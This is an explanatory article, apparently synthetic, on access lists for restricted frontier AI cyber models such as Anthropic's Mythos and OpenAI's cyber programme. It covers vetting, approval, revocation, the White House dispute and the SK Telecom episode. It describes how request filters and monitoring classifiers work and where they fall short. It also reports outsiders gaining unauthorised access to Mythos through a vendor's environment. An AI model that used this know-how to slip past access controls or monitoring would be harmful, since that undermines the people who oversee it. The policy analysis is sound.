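# Access lists for restricted frontier AI models

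## Restricted models and lists of permitted users

An access list records which organisations may use a restricted model. A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer offers only to selected users because of what it can do. The listed organisations are called downstream organisations because they use the model but did not develop it. Such lists drew wide attention in April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations the model for defensive security work, named Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among the partners and mentioned over 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Trusted Access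 for Cyber. Much of the trouble with these lists arises because two parties, usually a developer and a government, need to agree on who is on the list and sometimes do not.

### Why restrict by user

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system often used to run firewalls. An attacker could have used it to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw, and a patch followed. A criminal with the same model could have found the same flaw and kept it secret.

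The usual way to keep a model from doing harm is a filter, a program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. But in computer security, the same request is often useful from one person and dangerous from another. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. Defenders use such exploits to check that a patch works, and attackers use them to break in. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a user whom OpenAI had verified, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit, but it still refused to run it against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version with stricter checks on its users, did so. The same request got different responses depending on how much OpenAI knew about the user, the systems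 they were targeting and their authority to test them. A filter that works only from the text of a request cannot establish any of this, because users can falsely claim to be authorised.

Filters are still important, and Anthropic built Fable 5, the general-release version of the model underlying Mythos 5, around them. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 sends some high-risk security and biology requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had set the filter conservatively and that it would also reroute some legitimate security work. An access list lets some of the affected defenders use the capabilities that the filter blocks. Anthropic still divided access this way in late 2026. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as one underlying model,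 with Mythos going only to vetted organisations.

All of this assumes that the capability is real, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested it from outside the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

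The simulation was easier to attack than a real target because it had no active defenders and little of the protective software that companies often run, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The testers also gave the model initial access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access, and says it cannot tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones. Even this limited claim is a fair reason to be cautious about who gets the model.

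### The life of one entry

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes most of the stages between proposing a user for an access list and removing them from it. It is a help page for security teams applying for Mythos and for lighter safeguards on other Claude models.

The first stage is nomination. Anthropic picked the launch partners for Project Glasswing, and Axios reported that other organisations then spent two months lobbying for access. In the Verification Program, organisations nominate themselves, each through one application filed by an account owner or administrator. Governments and cloud companies that resell the model could also nominate organisations. Whoever nominates needs to know which organisations look after systems that many others depend on, and those may not be the ones pressing hardest for access.

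Vetting comes next: checking an organisation's identity, ownership, purpose and security. Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, as well as proof of identity from the person applying. It wants more for riskier work. Take a small penetration-testing firm, a business that breaks into clients' systems with their permission. If it has no industry accreditation or similar credential, it must show

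- business registration at least a year old,
- public information about its testing services,
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and
- a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check at the source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But for security controls, it asks the organisation to attest that they are in place, which is weaker proof.

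Ownership and foreign ties are harder to establish from documents. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons why an organisation might not get in, including the risk that somebody diverts the capability elsewhere or compels the organisation to hand over access. A government with intelligence services can probably judge both risks better than a software company can, which seems the best argument for giving it a part in vetting. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its own programme, asks for identification and a professional use case, but states that OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

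People disagree most about who should approve users. Anthropic decides most applications itself, but it reviews those for its most permissive tier together with the US government. In June 2026 the government approved a list directly. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the entities in an annex without an export licence, which US law can require before a company transfers controlled technology to a foreign country or person. Approval by developers and approval by the government both have critics. Developers that choose the users are also choosing their own customers, and Axios pointed out that selective access lets them make money from models they call dangerous. DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations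 or on what grounds, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in a post to "the government picking the customers". Whoever gives approval needs the results of the vetting and a clear statement of which model, how many people and what kind of work the approval covers.

Approved organisations must accept terms of use. Anthropic limits its members to security work on their own code, products and infrastructure unless they obtain a further approval, and it forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier. Under OpenAI's addendum, the customer must cover third-party claims that arise from misuse of its credentials, with no cap on its liability for those claims, which gives it a reason to monitor its own staff. A cloud reseller may add its own terms, and a government can attach conditions to a licence. All of them need to know whose systems the organisation will be testing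 to write sensible terms.

After approval, most business customers still have to activate their access. An administrator at the organisation must assign it to particular roles or workspaces. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud company must link their cloud account to their Anthropic account, and Anthropic says that Mythos arrives about five business days after approval. At this stage, the reseller needs to match a legal name to an account number. The gap between approval and activation is the natural time to tell anyone keeping a second copy of the list about a new name, because nobody at the new customer has used the model yet.

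By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. How much of it Anthropic can review depends partly on the reseller. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that offer Claude, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic limits the Verification Program there to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. A government would depend on the information that the developer or reseller passed on, unless it had arranged its own reporting.

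Renewal is a chance to check whether an old approval still fits, because owners, staff and the model itself change. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved version from further along in development). It finished the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April, though with so few attempts the rise could be luck. But it also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An approver who had relied on the April result would have underestimated what a later version under the same product name could do. Anthropic told existing Glasswing members that they needed no reapproval "for current models", which leaves room to require it for later ones. It has also tightened the conditions without reviewing each approval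 again, by requiring phishing-resistant logins even for the basic tier from 15 December 2026.

The last stage is revocation, which means withdrawing access from one organisation or from a whole class of users. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Government action can have a wider effect. The US export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut Mythos 5 down completely for two weeks. To cut off a single organisation, the developer and any reseller have to know all the accounts it uses to reach the model. There can be many, since one member of the Verification Program may link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects.

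### Three designs

A list of named organisations is the simplest design, and Project Glasswing began as one. Two parties can each keep a copy and compare them line by line. However, someone has to edit the list to add each organisation, and the first ones on it tend to be large firms the developer already knows.

The alternative is a rule that admits anyone who meets stated criteria. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which has tiers of verification, and most of Anthropic's Verification Program work this way. The list then consists of everyone admitted under the rule so far, and it can grow quickly. Anthropic, for example, aims to decide applications for its basic tier in two days. Outsiders can examine and debate the criteria without knowing who has recently been admitted.

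Under a third design, the government licenses each user. No one gets access without its approval, but every applicant has to wait for the same office to decide. Real arrangements mix the designs. Lutnick's letter, for example, named specific organisations and exempted them from a licensing requirement.

A government that approved a fixed list of users should expect to hear about any addition, because it changes the agreement. If the government agreed only to criteria for choosing users, additions are normal, and it has no grounds for complaint unless the developer also promised to report them.

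### Whom an approval covers

Access lists usually name organisations, but the people who use the models are their employees and perhaps some outsiders. Lutnick's letter expressly covered the entities in the annex "and their foreign national employees", as quoted by Semafor. It had to mention these employees because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. Once an organisation is approved, Anthropic allows its administrators to add people without a new application. In the two higher tiers, Anthropic caps the number of users at 75 and 25, and new users must belong to the team that the organisation named when it applied.

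Contractors should be assessed separately from the organisations that hire them. When an organisation uses outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos in April partly because one of its members was a third-party contractor. Approving an organisation therefore does not determine who else can gain access through it.

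When an organisation has a parent or subsidiaries, it can be unclear which companies count as part of it. Anthropic approves each account separately, so a sister company with its own account has to apply for itself. A parent company can create the risks of diversion and compelled access even if none of its staff ever logs in, because it may be able to order the subsidiary to share what it has, and a foreign parent may itself be under orders from its government. A vetter who looks only at the applicant will miss these risks.

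Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when a user can prompt the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. On that reasoning, an approved security firm may serve customers who are on no list, provided that Anthropic has approved the service and the customers cannot prompt the model themselves.

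### Undisclosed additions

An undisclosed addition is an organisation that receives access before the other party to the list knows its name. The other party may never hear of the organisation, may learn the number of organisations but not their names, or may learn the name only after access has begun.

A government may learn how many organisations have access to a restricted model before it learns their names. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product* cites two White House officials who said that the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, that Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and that their names did not arrive until days later. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this account, saying that the company had not withheld a partner's name and had shared it with national security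 partners. Both accounts could be true if one part of the government had a name that another part lacked, so any agreement about a list needs to specify which office the developer must tell.

An addition to the list is still disclosed if the other party to the list has the name, even when the public does not. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that the company had declined to name the new groups. In Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, a source said the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was among the organisations that Anthropic had not named. An intelligence agency has obvious reasons to want its name withheld from the public.

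The harm depends on what the government learns and when. If it does not know that an organisation has been added, it cannot ask about it. If it learns only how many organisations were added, it can ask about them but cannot check who owns them or whom they work for. If it learns an organisation's name late, it can run those checks and demand revocation, but by then the organisation may have used the model for days or weeks, and closing the account does not take back the vulnerabilities it has already found.

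## Project Glasswing and the White House objection of April 2026

Anthropic drew up the first list for Project Glasswing itself and announced it on 7 April 2026. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The list also included more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, describing them only as ones that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure".

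That description was also the closest thing to a published criterion. AWS's launch notice, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), added that priority went to "internet-critical companies" and to open-source maintainers whose software reaches hundreds of millions of users. Neither notice set a minimum size or addressed whether foreign ownership counted against a candidate. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, mentions "carefully vetted partners", but its passage on cyber safeguards doesn't explain the vetting. Anthropic gave a figure only when it announced a larger expansion in June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

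Most organisations could not apply. AWS told customers that its account teams would contact those on the "allow-list". Dora, a writer for the AI company WaveSpeed's blog, spent about forty minutes looking for a request form and found only documentation describing access as "invitation-only". Anthropic made an exception for maintainers of open-source software, who could ask for access through an existing programme. Anyone else who was not invited had no decision to appeal, and might never know whether Anthropic had considered them. In September, Anthropic's documentation still listed *Claude Mythos 5.1* as available by invitation only. When Anthropic opened the Cyber Verification Program to Mythos applicants in October, it moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier.

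Members could use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities in their own code, test compiled programs without access to the source code, secure laptops and other endpoints, and run penetration tests. They could also scan open-source software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Once the preview ended, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned.

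The model itself put up less resistance to misuse than a general-release model would. Anthropic ran classifiers, programs that sort requests, to watch for three kinds of activity:

- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms,
- high-risk work that sometimes has a good purpose, such as developing exploits, and
- ordinary security work with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

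It chose not to block any of them, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption. Monitoring could therefore prompt a response to misuse, but the main protection was restricting who had access.

Anthropic restricted the model by choice. It states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic could have admitted 500 organisations instead of 50.

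### What outsiders could check

Reports differed on how many organisations were on the list. Axios reported a total of around 40, of which Anthropic had announced 12. Fortune (2026) reported roughly 40 in addition to the named companies, which matches Anthropic's launch page, and Anthropic later spoke of roughly 50 initial partners. Axios probably mistook the number of additional organisations for the total. By Anthropic's figures, about four in five members were not publicly named.

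An outsider checking the list would want to know whether the members maintain critical software, who owns them, and whether Anthropic favoured its business partners, but can learn little of this from the published names. Three of the eleven (AWS, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Claude through their clouds. Their inclusion has an innocent explanation, since they run much of the internet, but an outsider would want to check the other 40 for similar ties. The eleven are also not a fair sample, because a company deciding which names to announce has good reason to start with the reassuring ones.

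According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that participants had pushed for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and attracting attackers if their involvement became known. The original terms kept findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic began letting members disclose their involvement and share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public, provided they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to the company that contracts should not stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks, a complaint that concerned the findings more than the names. The new terms did not require members to identify themselves, so outsiders still did not learn about those that kept quiet. Anthropic's May update mentioned work by Cloudflare and Oracle, and said that a partner bank, which it did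 not name, had used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Anthropic was already publishing cryptographic hashes for many vulnerabilities that still lacked a patch. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and anyone who later sees the text can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic could also have published a hash of the membership list, adding random characters so that nobody could recover the names by guessing. A government that received the list in May could then have checked that it matched the April list. The hash would not have shown that the list was complete.

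Whether a list is complete also depends on whom one counts. Many partners had used Mythos for several weeks before the launch. Anthropic had also given versions of the model to outside testers, including the research groups METR and Epoch AI and some government organisations that it did not name. Testers can have access without belonging to Glasswing, so two people counting "organisations with access" in good faith could reach different totals.

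### The government as user, applicant and critic

While Anthropic was inviting companies to join Project Glasswing, it was also fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A news report reposted on longform.social dates the designation to 3 March and says that on 8 April, the day after Glasswing launched, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it.

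In practice the designation applied to only part of the government. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts, and companies working with the military had to remove Anthropic's software from that work. Anthropic could still do business with other agencies while the case continued. President Trump had told all agencies to stop using its products, but the litigation had put that order on hold.

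Several civilian agencies wanted access to Mythos. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the power grid and the financial system, could use the model to find where companies and local governments were open to attack. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, answered the agencies' questions with an email headed "Mythos Model Access". In it, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote that the government wanted safeguards in place before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to the Miami Herald. An official soon clarified in Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) that the office's review did not give agencies access, and the office was not planning any change of policy.

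The National Security Agency seems not to have waited. Two sources told Axios that it was using Mythos, and one said that use was wider within the Defense Department, which oversees the agency. The department was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Yet CyberScoop (2026) reported that on 28 April Barbaccia said no federal agency had deployed the model. He may not have counted tests as deployment, may not have been speaking for the intelligence agencies, or may not have known. Outsiders had no way to tell because most of the list was secret.

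The dispute reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on Friday 17 April, when she and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon quarrel separate from the company's dealings with other departments. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking said he accepted that Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here". Both sides called the meeting productive. The White House said they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for scaling the technology but did not specify them.

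Not everyone in the administration welcomed the improved relations with Anthropic. One official accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos to win friends in government. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic stood to make money from the model, but the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the danger was real.

### The unauthorised access

A small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment, in a statement to the news agency AFP published in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It also told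 TechCrunch that it had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems, according to Developments Today's *Anthropic investigates reported access to Mythos*.

If the reports are right, the April incident could have happened even with a flawless list. The list depends on accounts, passwords and network rules to enforce it, and many people who are not on it work close to those controls, including the developer's staff, contractors and suppliers. The reported weak point was at a vendor to Anthropic, so a government investigation of every Glasswing member would have missed it.

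A developer can keep a list of its vendors as well as its customers and hold both to the same security requirements. It can also compare the accounts in use with its list of approved organisations, which should expose any account that belongs to none of them. That comparison will miss a stranger using an approved organisation's account. The developer would then have to notice odd behaviour, which a careful intruder may not show. Anthropic had chosen not to block risky cyber requests, so the model may also have refused few of an intruder's requests, unless the vendor's environment had stricter settings.

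### Seventy more organisations

By late April Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies and organisations to the 50 or so already using Mythos, for a total of about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on Wednesday 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, and an official confirmed this to Bloomberg that night. The official, who asked for anonymity, said members of the administration had told Anthropic that they disagreed (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Some accounts gave only the total. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), for example, described a plan to expand access to 120 companies.

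The officials had two concerns, misuse and computing capacity.

More members mean more places from which access can leak. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 40 per cent for 50 organisations and 70 per cent for 120. But the result depends heavily on how secure each member is. If stricter vetting cut the individual risk to 0.4 per cent, the chance for 120 organisations would be 38 per cent, slightly below the figure for the original 50. A government worried about leaks should therefore care at least as much about security requirements as about the number of members.

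The known incidents don't make a strong case for stopping at 50 either, because neither depended on how many organisations were in Glasswing. One was the unauthorised access through a vendor. In the other, at the end of March, human error at Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Both are good reasons to doubt how carefully Anthropic and its suppliers handled sensitive material, and to ask Anthropic to fix that before adding members.

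Delay also had a downside, because seventy more organisations would presumably have found many more vulnerabilities. By 22 May, Anthropic said, its partners had found more than ten thousand of high or critical severity in their software, an average of around 200 each. But Anthropic also said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them. It had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, of which 75 had been patched so far, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Early access was therefore less useful where overworked volunteers did the repairs than for companies that maintain their own code.

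The second concern was computing capacity. When demand exceeds what a model's specialised computers can handle, users wait longer or run into limits. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Officials feared that in the meantime more users could limit the government's own access.

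Whether the capacity concern is a safety reason depends on what the government was doing with the model. If an agency was using Mythos to find security holes in systems that support the power grid, a week's delay would leave those holes open a week longer, so protecting the agency's share of the capacity would also protect the public. But the same argument would apply to any scarce product, even a harmless one, and it has no bearing on whether one of the 70 would misuse the model or let it leak. Anthropic could also have addressed the concern without keeping them out, by reserving capacity for the government or capping how much each new member used. A government can fairly ask which defenders should go first, but the answer should rest on usage figures and on how badly each organisation needs the model.

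The government also had an interest in the outcome, because it used Mythos itself and stood to get better service if other organisations were refused access. A water company waiting for an invitation could reasonably wonder whether that interest had counted for more than the government's judgement of who should have the model. The reported facts don't support The Next Web's stronger claim that the government had apparently sought to monopolise the model's capabilities for its own use. The objection concerned new members, and there is no sign that officials asked Anthropic to cut off any of the companies it had already admitted.

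### What force the objection had

In a statement quoted by Axios, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to the capacity concern by saying that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". The quoted statement contained no capacity figures and nothing about misuse. The White House spoke only in general terms about balancing innovation and security while cooperating with the private sector.

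News reports differed on how far the administration had gone. The Decoder said that the White House had rejected the plan, and The Next Web described Anthropic as "now blocked" from expanding. The official who spoke to Bloomberg described only a disagreement. Neither The Next Web nor Security Boulevard mentions an order, a licence condition or a statute, and Anthropic had restricted the model voluntarily. On this evidence, Anthropic was legally free to send out the 70 invitations despite the objection. A binding order came only in June, under export-control law.

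Defying the White House would have been risky for Anthropic, though. On the same Wednesday, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, including Mythos. Anthropic badly needed that guidance. The Pentagon had not softened, and the next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company. With a court case under way and a possible return to government work on offer, Anthropic had good reason to treat the White House's disagreement as close to a veto.

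Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when the government regulates by contract, the agency negotiating it gains enormous power because the contract's terms in effect become the administration's policy. Other agencies that dislike the result then look for exceptions, she said. She was talking about the Pentagon's failed negotiations, but the objection to the 70 organisations had a similar cause. The White House could influence the list because Anthropic wanted its business and goodwill, and no legislature had decided how far that influence should go. Security Boulevard concluded that for companies hoping to buy such models, official acceptance might affect availability as much as technical capability does.

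An informal objection is also vague. A written order would normally have specified its scope and grounds, and Anthropic could have challenged it in court. The public accounts don't make clear whether the White House objected to particular organisations, to all 70, or to any growth before the new chips arrived. They also don't show whether officials expected to be told about every later addition. The two sides may have understood these points differently.

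On 22 May Anthropic still reported about 50 partners and said it would work with the US and allied governments to add more. On 2 June it announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Its announcement does not mention the April objection, but the timing suggests that the objection delayed the expansion by about a month and gave the government a larger role in it.

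## The 111 approved organisations and the roughly 50 others

Nearly everything known about the 111 organisations the White House approved for Mythos, and the roughly 50 others that turned out to have access already, comes from one Washington Post article, *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. It appeared on 15 June, and The Spokesman-Review also ran it. The Post attributed the account of the list to one of the two unnamed officials it cited. Anthropic did not publish the list, and the White House declined to comment.

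### The order of events

The Post says only that Anthropic handed over the list several weeks before the article, so probably in May. The first firm date is Tuesday 2 June, when Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Bloomberg, that would bring the total to about 200. Anthropic wrote that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, so some of the 150 were probably still waiting that day.

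The launch partners that Anthropic named in April were all based in the United States. The expansion added foreign power, water, healthcare and telecoms organisations, so anyone vetting members also had to consider what other governments might ask of those organisations.

Anthropic did not disclose the new names, but the press soon reported some of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. The Financial Times also named Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

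SK Telecom seems to have joined late. The evening before it announced that it had joined, *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium* (Ko, 2026) described the carrier as still moving to join. SK Telecom had stepped back earlier, and Ko thought South Korea's entry into OpenAI's access programme had helped change its mind. In the announcement, SK Telecom also said it had early access to Mythos, according to Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative*. Yoon, a reporter for the news site Edaily, dates the announcement to 4 June. By then industry sources were telling Herald Business that SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body, already had access. Digital Today quoted SK Telecom as saying it was testing the model "in accordance with strict regulations and management guidelines".

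Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, relaying a Wired report, says the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access shortly after the June expansion, and that Anthropic complied immediately. This was days before 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls after a warning from Amazon about Fable 5. If access began around the time of the announcement, SK Telecom had the model for about a week at most.

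None of these accounts gives the date when Anthropic told officials about the roughly 50, and the evidence conflicts. The Post reports that officials began weighing sanctions weeks before 12 June. In Axios' *They screwed us*, written over the weekend after the order, the White House says it first threatened export controls "a couple of weeks ago", after learning about the foreign recipient. Two weeks before that weekend, at the end of May, SK Telecom had not announced anything and, if Ko is right, had not yet joined. The officials may have been rounding up from about ten days, or SK Telecom may have been using Mythos before either company said so.

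The seriousness of the delay over names depends on when it happened. If Anthropic handed over the names several days after 2 June, the Financial Times had already named SK Telecom. Officials could have started asking about that company straight away, although they would still have needed the full list from Anthropic. If the wait came in late May, they could not have started early.

### Who was on the list of 111

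Reports differ on whether the 111 organisations already had the model or were waiting to join. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says Anthropic was planning to add them to Glasswing. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026), a machine-translated report from the Korean broadcaster SBS, says they already had early access. Both were retelling the Post's report, which uses the phrase "slated to receive". That wording suggests planned additions, but it would also fit a list that mixed existing members with new ones.

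The totals also point towards planned additions, though not conclusively. If the 111 were all new, Anthropic had added about 161 organisations, including the other 50 or so, which is reasonably close to the "approximately 150" in its announcement. Adding the 50 original partners gives 211, close to Bloomberg's figure of about 200. If the 111 included the original partners, the total is only about 161, some 40 short of Bloomberg's figure. On the other hand, the expansion that the White House opposed in April would have produced a list of about 120, which is close to 111. A source also told Reuters in late June that Glasswing included about 100 organisations (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). That is well below Bloomberg's figure, and could mean that many of the newcomers had never started or that the source was counting something else.

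A simple misunderstanding could explain the numbers only if the official who described the list was badly confused. In that case, Anthropic would have submitted only its planned additions, and officials would later have mistaken the 50 original partners for new names. But the White House had known since April that about 50 organisations were using Mythos. The Post also says that officials found the South Korean carrier when Anthropic finally handed over the missing names, and SK Telecom was not an original partner.

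The available figures don't show which model the list was for. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* says that the government was reviewing early access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic's June announcement concerned Mythos Preview. If the 111 organisations were to get the newer model first, many of them may already have had the older one, and there would be no reason to expect the list to add up with Glasswing's membership.

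Reports also disagree about which list SK Telecom was on. The Asia Business Daily places the company among the additional names. Kim puts it on the list that Anthropic had submitted, and so does Gyu (2026) in *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model*. If they were right, the administration would have approved SK Telecom and then blamed Anthropic for admitting it. But both relied on the Post, whose account clearly implies that SK Telecom was one of the roughly 50.

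### Comparing the approved list with the active list

If the government keeps a list of approved organisations and Anthropic keeps a list of those with active access, removing the approved names from Anthropic's list leaves the organisations that have access without approval. If all 111 approved organisations and 50 others had active access, 50 of the 161, or 31 per cent, lacked approval.

That percentage assumes that every approved organisation had started using Mythos. Some may not have, because approval and activation are separate steps. If fewer had started, organisations outside the approval would make up a larger share of users and be harder to notice by counting.

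| Approved and active | Active without approval | Total active | Share without approval | Total active minus 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 50 | 161 | 31% | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 130 | 38% | 19 |
| 61 | 50 | 111 | 45% | 0 |

In the last row, the government has approved 111 organisations and Anthropic reports 111 users. Almost half of those users are organisations the government never reviewed, even though the totals match. A total above 111 proves that at least one user joined without approval, but if the total is 111 or less, the only way to check is to compare the names.

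The unapproved share also depends on whether the 111 were all planned additions. If they were, the original 50 partners also belong on the active list, which brings it to 211 users, and the roughly 50 others make up 24 per cent of them. But Anthropic chose the original partners itself, and no report says that the government approved them individually. Counting them as unapproved too would raise the share to 47 per cent.

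Comparing names takes care because a Korean company may appear as "SKT" in one record and under its full legal name in another, and a subsidiary may share most of its name with its parent. Using registration numbers avoids most of these mix-ups. Each entry also needs dates, and public accounts of SK Telecom's case give only some of them.

| What to record | What is known for SK Telecom |
|---|---|
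| Government receives the name | No date; officials say some days after they learned the number |
| Government approves | No approval reported |
| Access begins | By 3 or 4 June, when the company announced it |
| Government asks for revocation | After the 2 June expansion, before 12 June |
| Access ends | Immediately after the request |

The date SK Telecom's access began and the date the government received its name would have settled most of the argument. If access began first, SK Telecom was an undisclosed addition for the days in between. Anthropic presumably has the first date in its account records. The second should be in an email, along with the name of the office that received it, and in this case the office matters as much as the date.

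SK Telecom joined and left within about a week, so the two sides could have missed it entirely if they compared lists of current users only once a month. Closed accounts therefore have to stay on the list, with their closing dates. Even if the two sides compared lists daily, they would find a new organisation only after it had started using the model. To prevent that, the developer would have to set up its account system so that nobody could give a new organisation access until its entry showed that the government had the name.

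### SK Telecom and its parent

SK Telecom invested in Anthropic in 2023, and Ko calls it a strategic investor. Samsung and SK hynix, which received Mythos in the same expansion, had also invested in Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. All three were plausible candidates even without their investments, because many people depend on South Korean memory chips and on the country's largest mobile network. There is no evidence that any of them got access because it invested. But a developer that vets its own shareholders has a motive to be lenient and will find it hard to show afterwards that it wasn't, so a second reviewer with no stake in the company is useful.

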